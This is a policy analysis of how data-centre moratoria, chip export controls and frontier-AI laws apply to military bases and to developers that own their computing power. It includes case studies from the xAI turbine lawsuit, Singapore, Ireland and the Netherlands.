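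Local opposition can still affect which company wins a lease, or whether one bids at all. In its November request, the Army requires data centre developers to assess likely opposition and explain how they would respond. This gives residents some influence over the choice, but only as long as the Army takes their opposition into account.

### Would a national moratorium stop the Pentagon?

Federal immunity and enclave status are no defence against an act of Congress. S.4214, the national moratorium bill, has no military exemption, so a private tenant such as Carlyle would have to stop building like any other developer. It is less clear whether the bill would stop the Pentagon from building its own data centre, because the text before the Senate has no clause that binds federal agencies.

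Courts presume that the word "person" in a federal statute does not include the government. In *Return Mail v. Postal Service* (2019), the Postal Service had challenged a company's patent through a procedure open to any "person" who did not own the patent. The Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the Postal Service could not use the procedure, because nothing in the law clearly showed that Congress meant to include federal agencies. Courts sometimes set the presumption aside. In *Nardone v. United States* (1937), the Court held that a law against wiretapping by any "person" covered federal agents, because Congress had wanted to prevent a wrong that agents could commit as easily as anyone else.

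S.4214 would halt construction itself, at sites that the same "entity" owns or operates, and does not use "person" for the builder. A government department is an entity in everyday English, and the Dictionary Act, which defines "person" for federal statutes generally, does not define "entity". This supports the argument that the Pentagon is covered. However, the Supreme Court held in *United States v. United Mine Workers* (1947) that general words should not take away the government's existing rights unless Congress expressly says so. The government's power to build on its own bases is one of those rights.

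Other parts of the bill suggest that its drafters had private owners in mind. The Secretary of Energy would have to publish reports that include every AI data centre's agreements with "government entities" and a certification that the centre had used no federal, state or local subsidies. The certification makes little sense for a building that the government paid for. The reporting requirement also has no exception for classified information, which would be strange if Congress expected the reports to cover secret military sites. A court would probably decide that the Pentagon could keep building.

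Congress could remove the doubt with a sentence or two. The Fair Credit Reporting Act defines "person" to include any "government or governmental subdivision or agency". In *Department of Agriculture v. Kirtz* (2024), the Supreme Court held unanimously that this definition was clear enough to let a borrower sue a federal agency. A moratorium could likewise define "entity" to include every federal department and agency, name military installations, and cover construction by contractors and tenants.

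A ban covering military land would need to spell out how it is enforced. In *Department of Energy v. Ohio* (1992), the Supreme Court held that Congress had not clearly agreed to let states fine federal facilities for past violations of pollution laws, even though the facilities had to obey those laws. S.4214 leaves enforcement to the Secretary of Energy, who would have to inspect bases run by another department that answers to the same president. The Energy Department has also offered land for data centres at four of its own sites, including Idaho National Laboratory and Oak Ridge. Outsiders could use the general statute on challenging agency decisions to ask a court to cancel an unlawful lease, but S.4214 doesn't give them a right to sue whoever is building. An explicit ban would be more secure if it included that right.

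### Amendments on base data centres

Rep. Rashida Tlaib, a Michigan Democrat, offered an amendment to a defence spending bill that would have banned AI data centres on all federal land, including military installations. Republicans on the committee rejected it, Mother Jones reported in July 2026, and Tlaib reintroduced it as a separate bill. Because the proposal explicitly covers military land, it would avoid much of the uncertainty around S.4214, but the Pentagon could still rent computing power from data centres on private land.

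Rep. Cory Mills, a Florida Republican, had more success with a narrower measure that would prohibit data centres on bases from using Chinese-built components. The House Armed Services Committee included it in its version of the 2027 defence authorisation bill, the annual bill that sets military policy but does not provide the money. Mother Jones described it as the only measure in that version regulating base data centres, so Tlaib's ban was not included. Mills's measure will become law only if it remains in the final text that both chambers pass.

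The Army objected that the Mills measure would create an "unworkable standard" and drive away commercial partners, along with more than $1.3 billion in private investment. The measure's effect would depend on what counts as a component. Developers could manage a ban on Chinese-built servers, but a ban that covered every circuit board, battery and transformer part could stop a project as effectively as a moratorium. The Army does not oppose all such limits, since its own November request restricts where developers can get equipment and certain batteries.

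Other lawmakers proposed making the Pentagon brief Congress on the effects on nearby communities before construction and publish annual reports afterwards, according to Raw Story's *'It's just not right'* (2026), which cites Politico. Rep. John Garamendi, a California Democrat, questioned whether data centres belonged on bases at all, given how much energy and water they use. The proposed requirements would make it harder to start a project without Congress noticing, but they would not stop one.

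### The lawsuit over xAI's turbines

The federal government has tried to end a pollution lawsuit over the power supply of Colossus 2, xAI's data centre in Memphis, partly because the armed forces use xAI's Grok models. Colossus 2 is not on military land, so the case tests whether a company can gain some of the military's legal protection without moving to a base.

Colossus 2 gets its power from gas turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, just across the state line. The NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech in April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, which allows private citizens to sue polluters. Its complaint listed at least 27 turbines totalling 495 MW, about 40% of what Colossus 2's computing equipment needs. By October there were 69, according to Mississippi Today's *Judge denies Trump administration request to dismiss NAACP lawsuit against xAI* (2026). The NAACP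 wants the court to shut the turbines down until they have permits and pollution controls, and to impose penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation.

Mississippi's environmental regulator told the company in 2025 that it needed no air permits because its turbines sat on trailers and were "mobile" and "temporary". In January 2026, the federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) clarified in a rule that temporary turbines are still subject to pollution controls, according to Insurance Journal's *Why the Trump Administration Is Defending Musk’s xAI Data Centers in Court* (2026).

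On June 15, the government asked the court to let it join the case and then to dismiss the suit. *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (U.S. Department of Justice, 2026) quotes a declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who called Grok's continued operation "a matter of paramount national security". Stanley described Grok as one of only three leading proprietary models suitable for critical missions on both secret and top-secret networks. He said it had helped US forces strike 2,000 targets in 96 hours during Operation Epic Fury, the campaign against Iran. He warned that a shortage of energy or spare computing power could severely affect many tools that military and civilian staff use.

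The government claimed a general power to end citizen suits under the Clean Air Act, rather than arguing that national security exempts xAI from the Act. The Act lets the United States join any citizen's lawsuit, and the government said this must include an ordinary plaintiff's right to drop the case at an early stage. It added that because the penalties would go to the US Treasury, collecting them was the president's job, and private citizens could not insist on enforcement the president did not want. It also told the judge that she could not review its reasons for seeking dismissal. On that theory, Stanley's declaration was legally unnecessary, and the government could just as easily end a suit unrelated to national security, such as one against a paint factory.

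Harvard's Environmental and Energy Law Program called the Justice Department's intervention the first time the United States had joined a citizen suit against a private defendant to argue for its dismissal (*A Legal Challenge with Major Implications for Citizen Suits*). The NAACP replied that the Act gives the right to join to the head of the EPA, not to the Justice Department. The EPA's administrator, Lee Zeldin, then backed the motion (E&E News, *EPA joins DOJ’s legal defense of Musk’s xAI*).

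Judge Debra Brown ruled on October 19 that the government could join the case but could not end it. She found "no 'fairly possible' interpretation" of the Act that would let the government end the case, as quoted in *Judge throws out U.S. DOJ attempt to deny communities' day in court* (2026) by Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP. Brown explained that under the Act, the government could block a citizen suit only by bringing its own case against the polluter and pursuing it diligently. The EPA has not brought one. On Stanley's declaration, Brown said the court "does not consider the United States' national security concerns relevant", as quoted in Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit*.

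Four days later, the government filed a new claim for a declaration that it has the power to dismiss the suit (Moltzen, *Trump administration sues NAACP to kill pollution case against xAI*, 2026). On October 30, Brown also rejected xAI's attempt to have the case dismissed. She held that the turbines are not mobile sources and that citizen suits do not take over the president's powers, because plaintiffs sue in their own name over harm to themselves (The Vanguard USA, *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*, 2026). She was not bound by the Mississippi regulator's contrary view.

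These rulings favour the NAACP, but by early November they had not shut down any turbines, and its request for an immediate order was still pending. The company has promised to remove all 69 temporary turbines by July 2027. TecnoAndroid's *SpaceXAI, la causa NAACP sulle turbine a gas va avanti* (2026) reported that the company is building a permanent 1.2 GW plant to replace them, under a permit that Mississippi issued in March 2026. The lawsuit could therefore interrupt the power supply and cost the company a lot of money, but it is unlikely to close Colossus 2 permanently.

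On November 30, Setty (2026), in *Feds Seek Appeal On Bid To End NAACP's XAI Pollution Suit*, reported that the government had asked Brown to let it appeal her refusal to dismiss the case. If a higher court accepts the government's argument, the president could end citizen suits under the Clean Air Act against any data centre, whether or not the military uses it. Two data centres in San Antonio may already stand to benefit. The companies behind them told a Texas court in November that environmental groups were unconstitutionally exercising executive power by suing them, according to Mehta (2026), in *Data Center Cos. Challenge Constitutionality Of Citizen Suits*.

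## Do rules on chips and AI training reach computing power that its user owns?

Rules on AI developers apply to a model wherever it is trained, so a company does not escape them by owning the machines. Rules on chips apply when someone sells or exports the hardware, before it reaches a data centre. Rules on cloud providers do not reach a developer that uses its own data centre, because it has no provider. Lawmakers have left armed forces out of most rules on developers, but rules on chips can still reach them because they have to obtain the hardware.

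### Rules on cloud providers

A cloud provider can check who its customers are, notice when one of them starts a very large job, report it and cut the customer off. President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI relied on these abilities when it told the Commerce Department to make American providers verify foreign customers' identities and report those who trained large models that could help with cyberattacks. The department proposed a detailed rule in January 2024 but had not finished it when President Trump revoked the order a year later.

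When a company moves its training from rented machines to its own, the government no longer has an outside provider that could report how much computing the company uses. If customer checks applied to American developers, they would cover OpenAI and Anthropic, which rent most of their computing power, but not SpaceXAI's work at Colossus 2. The checks would also give companies that rent a reason to build their own data centres.

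The 2023 order covered this case by putting a separate duty on owners. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster had to tell the government where it was and how powerful it was. The duty applied to clusters in a single data centre with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ FLOP per second and machines networked at more than 100 gigabits per second. That is 50,000 H100-equivalents, or a site of about 50 MW. A company could have avoided reporting by spreading its chips over several smaller sites, but the owner of a single large private data centre would have had to report it, just as a cloud provider would.

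### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The US export rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 is the most ambitious attempt so far to control rented computing power. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs US export controls on chips, issued the rule to target Chinese companies that rent, in other countries, the advanced chips those controls bar them from buying. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) links this practice to a sharp rise in chip imports to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand. BIS (2026) said the rule would stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around the limits on physical shipments.

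The rule restricts the chips used to supply this computing power. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports, re-exports or transfers advanced chips needs a licence if they know that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" computing power to companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that "knowledge" includes being aware that something is highly probable.

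"Significant" means more than 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is roughly 16,000. The threshold is therefore about 750 H100s, a figure that The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) also gives, citing TechCrunch. Together, these chips can perform 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at 8-bit precision. At 30% of that speed, they would need more than eight months to perform 10²⁵ FLOP, so the threshold is well below the scale of a frontier developer.

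The export rule's threshold applies to "linked data centers" as well as single ones, so an owner cannot avoid it by splitting the chips between linked sites. Facilities are linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and copy data as a unified whole. S.4214, the federal moratorium bill, does not specify when distant sites count as one.

National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) explains that the rule also covers access through an intermediary, and that chips already installed abroad may need a new authorisation if their owner starts serving a restricted customer. Jones Day adds that a licence is required when someone uses remote access to train models for restricted companies. Chip sellers have to ask whether a foreign data centre's customers are restricted, and must treat a refusal to answer as a warning sign. Data centres that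 already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence. Chinese online shops and social networks can still rent machines for their recommendation systems.

BIS may be claiming more power than Congress gave it. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the bureau had previously advised that supplying computing capacity fell outside its rules, because the supplier ships nothing to the user. BIS had also supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new authority. It now maintains that its 2023 rules already prohibited these rentals, a claim that National Law Review treats with open disbelief. A successful lawsuit could reopen the rental market, but controls on chip sales would remain.

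### When a Chinese company or the Chinese state owns the chips

A Chinese company can't avoid the licence requirement by building its own data centre in Malaysia instead of renting one. BIS (2026) told exporters in May that chips for companies with Chinese headquarters or parents need a licence even when the site is in another country. The November rule added licence requirements for chips sent to Malaysia, Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but it exempts qualifying buyers with US headquarters if the exporter reports the sale.

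The November rule does not reach a company that runs its own chips in China, because no foreign data centre is involved. The older controls on shipments apply instead. Exporters generally need a licence to send China any data-centre chip rated at 4,800 TPP or more, which is less than a third of an H100's rating. Since January 2026, BIS has reviewed some of these licence applications case by case instead of presuming refusal. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) names Nvidia's H200 among the eligible chips and lists conditions that include sufficient supply in the United States, independent testing there and safeguards against remote access by others. Separate US rules restrict exports to the Chinese military.

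Once the chips are running in China, US officials have little power over what their owner trains on them. Chips designed and made in China are harder still to control. The United States can try to deny Chinese factories advanced manufacturing equipment, and it can stop foreign factories from making chips for Chinese designers. The November rule tightened the checks chipmakers must carry out on these designers.

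The United States has an elaborate system of export controls on AI chips, but it does not limit American companies or the US armed forces at home. When Nvidia sells chips to a buyer in Texas for use in Texas, the sale is not an export.

Export controls also do not usually require customers to give up chips they already have. BIS's May guidance allowed "bona fide operators" of data centres to keep using and servicing their chips if they otherwise complied with the rules, although Holland & Knight (2026) points out that the guidance did not define "bona fide operators".

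### Rules on the developer or the model

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The company behind the model must notify the European Commission, test the model, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Act applies to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, wherever the company is based and whoever owns the computers used for training.

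California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers of AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning. They must publish information about a new model before releasing it and report critical safety incidents to the state. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Legislators amended it to resemble California's law, with the same compute and revenue thresholds.

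These thresholds cover training at sites that most construction limits miss. An 18 MW training site is too small for the limits in New York and Montgomery County, but with 18,000 H100-equivalents running at 30% of their peak speed, it would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in about 11 days and 10²⁶ in about 107 days. A company could not avoid the thresholds by dividing the work between several small sites, because compute is counted per model.

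A company that uses its model only internally has a better chance of avoiding the rules. The main duties in the EU's AI Act apply once a model is placed on the market, and the Act excludes research and development before that point. Its preamble also exempts models used for purely internal processes in some circumstances, but says that models with systemic risk should always face the relevant obligations. A developer that used a powerful private model only to design its successor could therefore dispute for some time whether the duties applied. California's law is clearer on internal use, because it requires large developers to regularly send the state summaries of their assessments of the catastrophic risk from such use.

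All three laws depend heavily on what developers report about themselves. If a developer rents its machines, an inspector could check its figures against the provider's bills, but if it owns them, the inspector would need access to the developer's own records or power meter. None of the laws requires a developer to get permission before it begins training. The European Commission can order a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market, which hurts a company that wants to sell there but does not shut down its data centre.

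The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 also required licences to export the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of some closed models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more. Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025) warned cloud providers that they could be aiding a violation if a customer trained such a model and exported it without a licence. A developer that trained one on its own machines would have needed the export licence itself. The Trump administration never enforced the rule, and BIS formally removed the control on weights in November 2026.

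### Proposals to block training

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced on September 23, 2026, would go much further than these laws. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had rules and a review process in place. Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, a reprint of the sponsors' statement, describes superintelligence as AI that exceeds human cognitive performance across most domains or could destroy or disempower humanity. Teknófilo's *La carrera de la IA podría tener un nuevo freno* (2026) reports that the pause would apply to systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a threshold that officials would adjust each year. Developers could train, modify or fine-tune those systems only to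 remove dangerous capabilities or disable them.

Bernie Sanders' proposed "superintelligence" ban would apply even to systems that developers run in their own data centres. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026), a critical article based on the bill's text, no person could develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with any of six "precursor" traits, such as the capacity to automate AI research, even internally. Reason argues that the best current models already have some of these traits by the sponsors' own account, so the bill could outlaw existing models as well as future ones.

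The bill is far from becoming law. *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban* (Landes, 2026) reports that it was still in committee in November and that Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections. Sanders plans to revive it when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. President Trump, who would have to sign it, has resisted calls for more oversight, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

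Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants the government to be able to stop particular models rather than impose a general pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He also sets out five principles there for a law on frontier AI. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) lists what they would involve: risk assessments before a company trains a model or uses it internally, independent testing, evaluators inside the companies, a possible wait of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model helps develop its successor, and safety thresholds that companies must meet before going further. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary, summarises the testing principle as letting the government block internal training and use, as well as commercial release, if the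 risk is unacceptable.

That power would reach a self-built site more directly than the European or American laws in force, because it would apply before the model existed and would not depend on a sale. Its effectiveness would depend on the quality of the evidence. The AI commentator Zvi, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports mandatory risk reports but doubts that a law could specify them well enough to stop a determined company from gaming them. Evaluators with real access to a company's computers would partly replace the outside view a cloud provider has, although Zvi thinks companies have so far granted less access than they promised.

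| Rule | Threshold | Does it apply when the developer owns the machines? |
|---|---|---|
| US order of 2023, reports on models (revoked) | More than 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Yes |
| US order of 2023, reports on clusters (revoked) | 10²⁰ FLOP per second in one data centre | Yes, the owner had to report |
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP | Yes, if the model goes on the EU market; disputable if it stays in-house |
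| California's SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Yes |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | More than 10²⁶ operations | Yes |
| US remote access rule of November 2026 | 12,000,000 TPP, or 1.5 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per second at 8 bits | Not to a Chinese company's own chips in China, which fall under older export controls |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (not law) | 10²⁵ operations for the pause; the permanent ban depends on capabilities | Yes |

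### Exclusions for defence

The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI systems that people supply or use "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The exclusion applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities", so it can cover a private contractor as well as a ministry. If someone also uses the system for civilian work, even temporarily, the Act applies to that use. A company that sold a model to the public could not claim the exclusion on the grounds that it had trained the model at a military base.

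The exclusion may not cover the largest models. It refers to AI "systems", whereas the 10²⁵ threshold applies to general-purpose "models", which the Act treats separately. The duties for models might therefore apply to a company that sold a European army a model for military use alone, though the company could argue strongly that they do not, because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states.

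The Council of Europe's convention on AI, a human rights treaty that opened for signature in 2024, goes further and excludes national defence altogether. Countries also need not apply it to activities that protect their national security interests, on the understanding that they respect international law and their own democratic institutions. Even without these exclusions, the convention would do little to limit the size of a training run, because it has no compute threshold and its obligations concern human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

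The 2023 US order required companies to report large models, so a contractor would have had to report one it built for the Pentagon, but the Pentagon would not have had to report one it built itself. The order left the rules for military and intelligence AI to a national security memorandum, which Biden signed in October 2024. California's SB 53 similarly excludes lawful federal government activity from its definition of catastrophic risk. Even without that exclusion, the state would have struggled to impose duties on the Pentagon, for the same constitutional reasons that protect bases from state permits.

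It is unclear whether the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would bind the Pentagon, as with S.4214. Sanders and Casar's one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, applies the ban to any "person or entity" and makes no exception for the armed forces, but it doesn't mention federal agencies.

The bill's penalties suit companies. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) explains that its "corporate death penalty" would force a company to dissolve and cancel its charter. This penalty can't be applied to the Army. Prison terms of up to 20 years could in principle apply to individual officials, even if their department does not count as a "person". The sponsors compare these terms with the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. That comparison doesn't support covering the Pentagon, because the Atomic Energy Act bans private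 people from making nuclear weapons but authorises the federal government to do so.

Even if the bill did not bind the Pentagon itself, it would make a military AI programme much harder to run. Contractors are persons and entities, so they could not build the forbidden systems for the military without an exemption. The Pentagon would have to rely on its own staff or ask Congress for an exemption. It might well ask, since the precursor traits Teknófilo lists include the ability to get into protected infrastructure without permission, which a military cyber unit would find useful.

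The duties in Amodei's outline, as Common Dreams lists them, apply to companies. They would therefore cover the developers that supply the Pentagon, but a law based on the outline would need separate wording to cover a defence laboratory that trained its own AI. Amodei opposes a pause partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Defence officials could use the same reasoning to ask for an exemption.

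An earlier Senate bill, S.2938, available on Congress.wiki, is narrower. It would require developers to take part in a federal evaluation programme and bar anyone from deploying an advanced system "for use in interstate or foreign commerce" without complying. That rule would clearly cover a company that sold access to a model from its own data centre, but probably not an agency that used its own model for intelligence work.

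### Which controls are hardest to avoid?

Chip controls have the best chance of reaching everyone, because companies and armed forces buy from the same few suppliers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors and dominates the packaging that joins them to their memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. With so few factories, governments could track each new chip from manufacture to installation or, as a last resort, stop production.

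This kind of control works the same way whether the computing power is in a private data centre or on a military base. Secret factories are not yet a realistic way around it, because plants that can make frontier chips are too large and complex to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this to hold for some years, but warn that the control will weaken if dangerous models come to need less computing power. Of the eight sets of treaty proposals they compare, six would track chip production, while only two would require cloud providers to check their customers and two would license developers or users.

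Chip controls also cannot target particular uses. A chipmaker cannot know whether a chip will train a frontier model or run a hospital's scheduling software, so a cap on production reduces the supply for both. Production limits also don't affect the millions of AI chips that companies already own. The main reason to have rules on developers as well is that they can restrict dangerous training runs without affecting other users, and they apply to chips already in place.

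A government is poorly placed to regulate its own armed forces. It wants the systems that the rules would restrict, it can classify the evidence, and the officials who would enforce the rules answer to the same leader as those who run the programme. The Pentagon buys chips from private companies, so a regulator could in principle restrict its supply, but that regulator could be the US government itself. The Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, has let presidents put military orders ahead of commercial ones. If a production cap caused a shortage, the Pentagon could use such a power to get its chips first. A cap would restrain armed forces only if the governments behind it counted military purchases towards the total and let someone else check the figures.

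## What happened where governments limited data centres or chips?

Limits on data centres in Singapore, Ireland and the Netherlands delayed some capacity and moved some elsewhere. Large companies kept building under older permits, in exempted areas or in neighbouring countries. US chip controls on China are a closer comparison for a limit on frontier AI. Chinese developers have kept producing strong models under those controls, but they have much less computing power than their American rivals and are some months behind them.

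### Singapore and Johor

Singapore's government stopped approving data centres in 2019 while it reviewed the industry, which used a lot of electricity and water, and lifted the pause in 2022. According to the property consultancy JLL, the freeze covered construction on existing sites as well as new ones, so companies had little scope to build more data centres for their own use. Projects already under way went ahead. Google opened its third Singapore data centre in August 2022, and Meta expected to open one in 2023.

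Singapore had about 1,000 MW of computing capacity in 2021, according to a minister's answer to parliament cited in *Building Green Data Centres* (2022), a briefing by the law firm Rajah & Tann. It had added 768 MW between 2015 and 2020, or roughly 150 MW a year, according to a report cited in iTnews Asia's *Singapore's new data centre rules may not fulfil local demand*. Three more years of approvals at that pace would have added about 450 MW. Singapore has since let the industry grow again, but slowly. Linklaters' *Singapore announces at least 300 megawatts increase in data centre capacity* reported that in May 2024 the country announced plans for at least 300 MW more in the near term.

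Developers turned to Johor, the Malaysian state just across the border. Fortune (2025) reported that Johor's capacity had grown from 10 MW to more than 1,500 MW in three years, which overstates the growth. The research firm DC Byte (2024) gave the same 1,500 MW total early in 2024, but its count included sites that were under construction, committed or at an early stage. *Johor leads Apac data centre boom as Malaysia tops construction* (Yaacob, 2026) cites figures from the consultancy Cushman & Wakefield showing that Johor had 1,110 MW in operation in the first half of 2026, with 602 MW under construction and 2,486 MW planned. Johor's operating capacity did pass Singapore's 2021 level, but Johor probably built most of it after the pause had ended.

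Singapore's pause was only one cause of this growth. AMRO's *Annual Consultation Report Malaysia 2026* (2026), by a regional body that monitors Asian economies, finds that the pause "helped boost" investment in Johor, and that investors from both the United States and China see Malaysia as neutral ground. Cheaper electricity and labour also attracted developers to Johor and to the Indonesian island of Batam. Borneo Bulletin's *Singapore's data centre investment prospects dim, says report* gives an estimate of 285 MW for Batam. Johor and Batam together now have about three times the 450 MW that Singapore would have added at its old pace, so most of what they built met new demand, unless Singapore's own growth would have sped up sharply.

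In November 2025 the state of Johor said it would stop approving the two most basic classes of data centre, which can use up to 50 million litres of water a day, according to The Star's *Malaysia’s data centre hub tightens approvals on water worries* (2025). Developers can still get approval for more advanced designs, which use far less water. A frontier developer would probably choose one of those anyway, so the restriction would hardly affect it.

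### Ireland's grid limits and the turn to gas

In 2021 Ireland's energy regulator, the Commission for Regulation of Utilities, halted new grid connections for data centres around Dublin. A company could still build a data centre if it found another source of power.

The industry's electricity use kept growing despite the halt, because sites that already had connections could keep adding servers. Ireland's statistics office, the CSO, found that data centres used 7,663 gigawatt-hours in 2025, an average load of about 875 MW. Their use rose 10% from 2024, while all other customers' use rose 2%. Data centres used 23% of the country's metered electricity in 2025, up from 5% in 2015.

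Developers without a grid connection turned to the gas network. A data centre with gas engines or turbines can run in "island mode", making its own electricity and taking none from the grid. In March 2023 Ireland's energy minister told the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas, that one data centre was doing this while it waited for its grid connection, and that eight of the 11 sites with gas contracts might do the same (Oireachtas, 2023). Later figures from another parliamentary answer (Oireachtas, 2024) and The Irish Times' *15 data centres awaiting decision on gas network connection* (2025) show how far demand for gas exceeded its use.

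| Figures from | Data centres with gas contracts | Already connected | Asking for a contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2024 | 11 (2,100 MW) | 5 (1,379 MW), of which fewer than three were using gas | 20 (8,787 MW) |
| June 2025 | 11 (2,100 MW) | 7 | 15 (about 5,300 MW) |

The megawatts in the table measure the peak flow of gas, and a power plant converts only about half of that into electricity. The 11 contracted sites could still have generated around 1,000 MW, more than all of Ireland's data centres used on average in 2025. Almost none of that private generating capacity existed in early 2024. Many developers wanted gas only for backup generators, so that they could disconnect from the grid when demand peaked.

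Government policy also closed much of this route. In July 2022 ministers said they did not support data centres that had no grid connection and ran mainly on their own fossil-fuel generation. Gas Networks Ireland, the state-owned network operator, then stopped signing contracts with new data centres while the regulator reviewed the policy. The Irish Times reported that Equinix, a large data centre company, had approval for a gas connection but could not build once its application for a grid connection had ended.

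The regulator reopened the grid to new data centres on December 12, 2025. Matheson's *Large Energy Users Connection Policy Decision* (2026) sets out the policy. Energy Connects' *Ireland Ends Moratorium on New Power Links to Data Centers* reports that a new data centre must install generators or batteries that can meet its full demand, and must supply power to the grid when needed. On-site generation, which started as a way around the limit, is now a condition for getting a connection.

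This moves part of the strain to the gas network. By August 2025, 17 power stations and data centres had applied for gas connections with a combined peak of 5,466 MW, as much as six large power stations burn. *CRU Proposed Direction on Interruptible Gas Connections* (2026), a guide by the law firm Philip Lee, explains that connecting all of them could leave the network 9% short by 2033 on the kind of winter day that comes once in 50 years. The regulator considered a moratorium on new gas connections but rejected it, partly because Ireland needs flexible gas plants to maintain its electricity supply when there is little wind. In June 2026 it proposed that Gas Networks Ireland should be able to cut off large new customers when supplies run short. The proposal would exempt power stations that sell into the wholesale electricity market, but not plants that serve only their owner's data centre.

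Interruptions like these would do less harm to AI training than to most other computing. Philip Lee points out that a company can postpone a training run for a few days, or bring it forward when forecasters expect a cold spell, whereas a chatbot has to answer its users at once. The Irish proposal might therefore suit a developer that wants a private research site better than it suits a cloud provider.

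### The Dutch ban on hyperscale sites

The Netherlands is the best test of whether a company can avoid a limit by building its own data centre, because the Dutch government aimed its limit at such sites. In February 2022 it barred new data centres that cover more than 10 hectares and have a grid connection of 70 MW or more. Data Center Dynamics' *Dutch government halts hyperscale data centers pending new rules* reported that the ban applied to in-house data centres for companies such as Facebook as well as to those built for rent. The government renewed the ban twice and made it permanent from January 2024.

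The explanatory note to the permanent rule, Staatsblad's *Besluit van 20 december 2023, houdende wijziging van Besluit kwaliteit leefomgeving* (2023), describes hyperscale sites as stand-alone facilities that one company operates, often for a single large customer. According to the note, smaller data centres with many tenants bring more economic benefit for the land they use. A company that builds its own data centre therefore has no advantage under the Dutch rule, and the note lists having a single user as one reason for treating such sites more strictly.

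Two areas are exempt, one around the port of Eemshaven in the north-east and the other a business park at Middenmeer, north of Amsterdam. Both already had hyperscale data centres, more renewable power than most of the country and less competition for land. Microsoft had nine data centres in Middenmeer by December 2025 and planned six more beside them, according to its *Notitie Reikwijdte en Detailniveau* (2025), which it prepared for an environmental assessment. In July 2026 the company bought another 37.5 hectares there for about €44 million but said it had no definite building plans, according to IO+'s *Microsoft buys land in Middenmeer for a new data center* (2026).

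At least seven very large data centres are also going ahead because their owners obtained most of the permits before the rules changed, according to the Dutch industry association, as cited in IO+'s *Construction of mega data centers continues despite opposition* (2026). Four of them are in Haarlemmermeer, the municipality around Schiphol airport.

Meta wanted to build its own hyperscale data centre in Zeewolde, and the local council changed its zoning plan to allow the project. But the Dutch government refused to sell land that Meta needed, as Data Center Dynamics' *Dutch government won't sell Zeewolde land to Meta* reported. Meta no longer plans to build there. Owning the land gave the government a more direct way to stop the project than its planning rules did.

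The ban does not cover data centres that use a lot of power but occupy little land. Microsoft will be the only tenant of three 85-metre towers that the British developer Pure DC is building in Amsterdam. Together they have a 99 MW connection, well above the 70 MW threshold, but cover only 2.2 hectares. Techzine's *Microsoft leases new hyperscale data center in Amsterdam* attributes their exemption to the developer's use of three separate permit applications. The housing minister rejected this explanation in answers published by the Tweede Kamer (2026), the lower house of parliament. She said the towers fall outside the ban even when officials count them as one site, because their combined area is too small. They would still fall outside it if the developer applied today.

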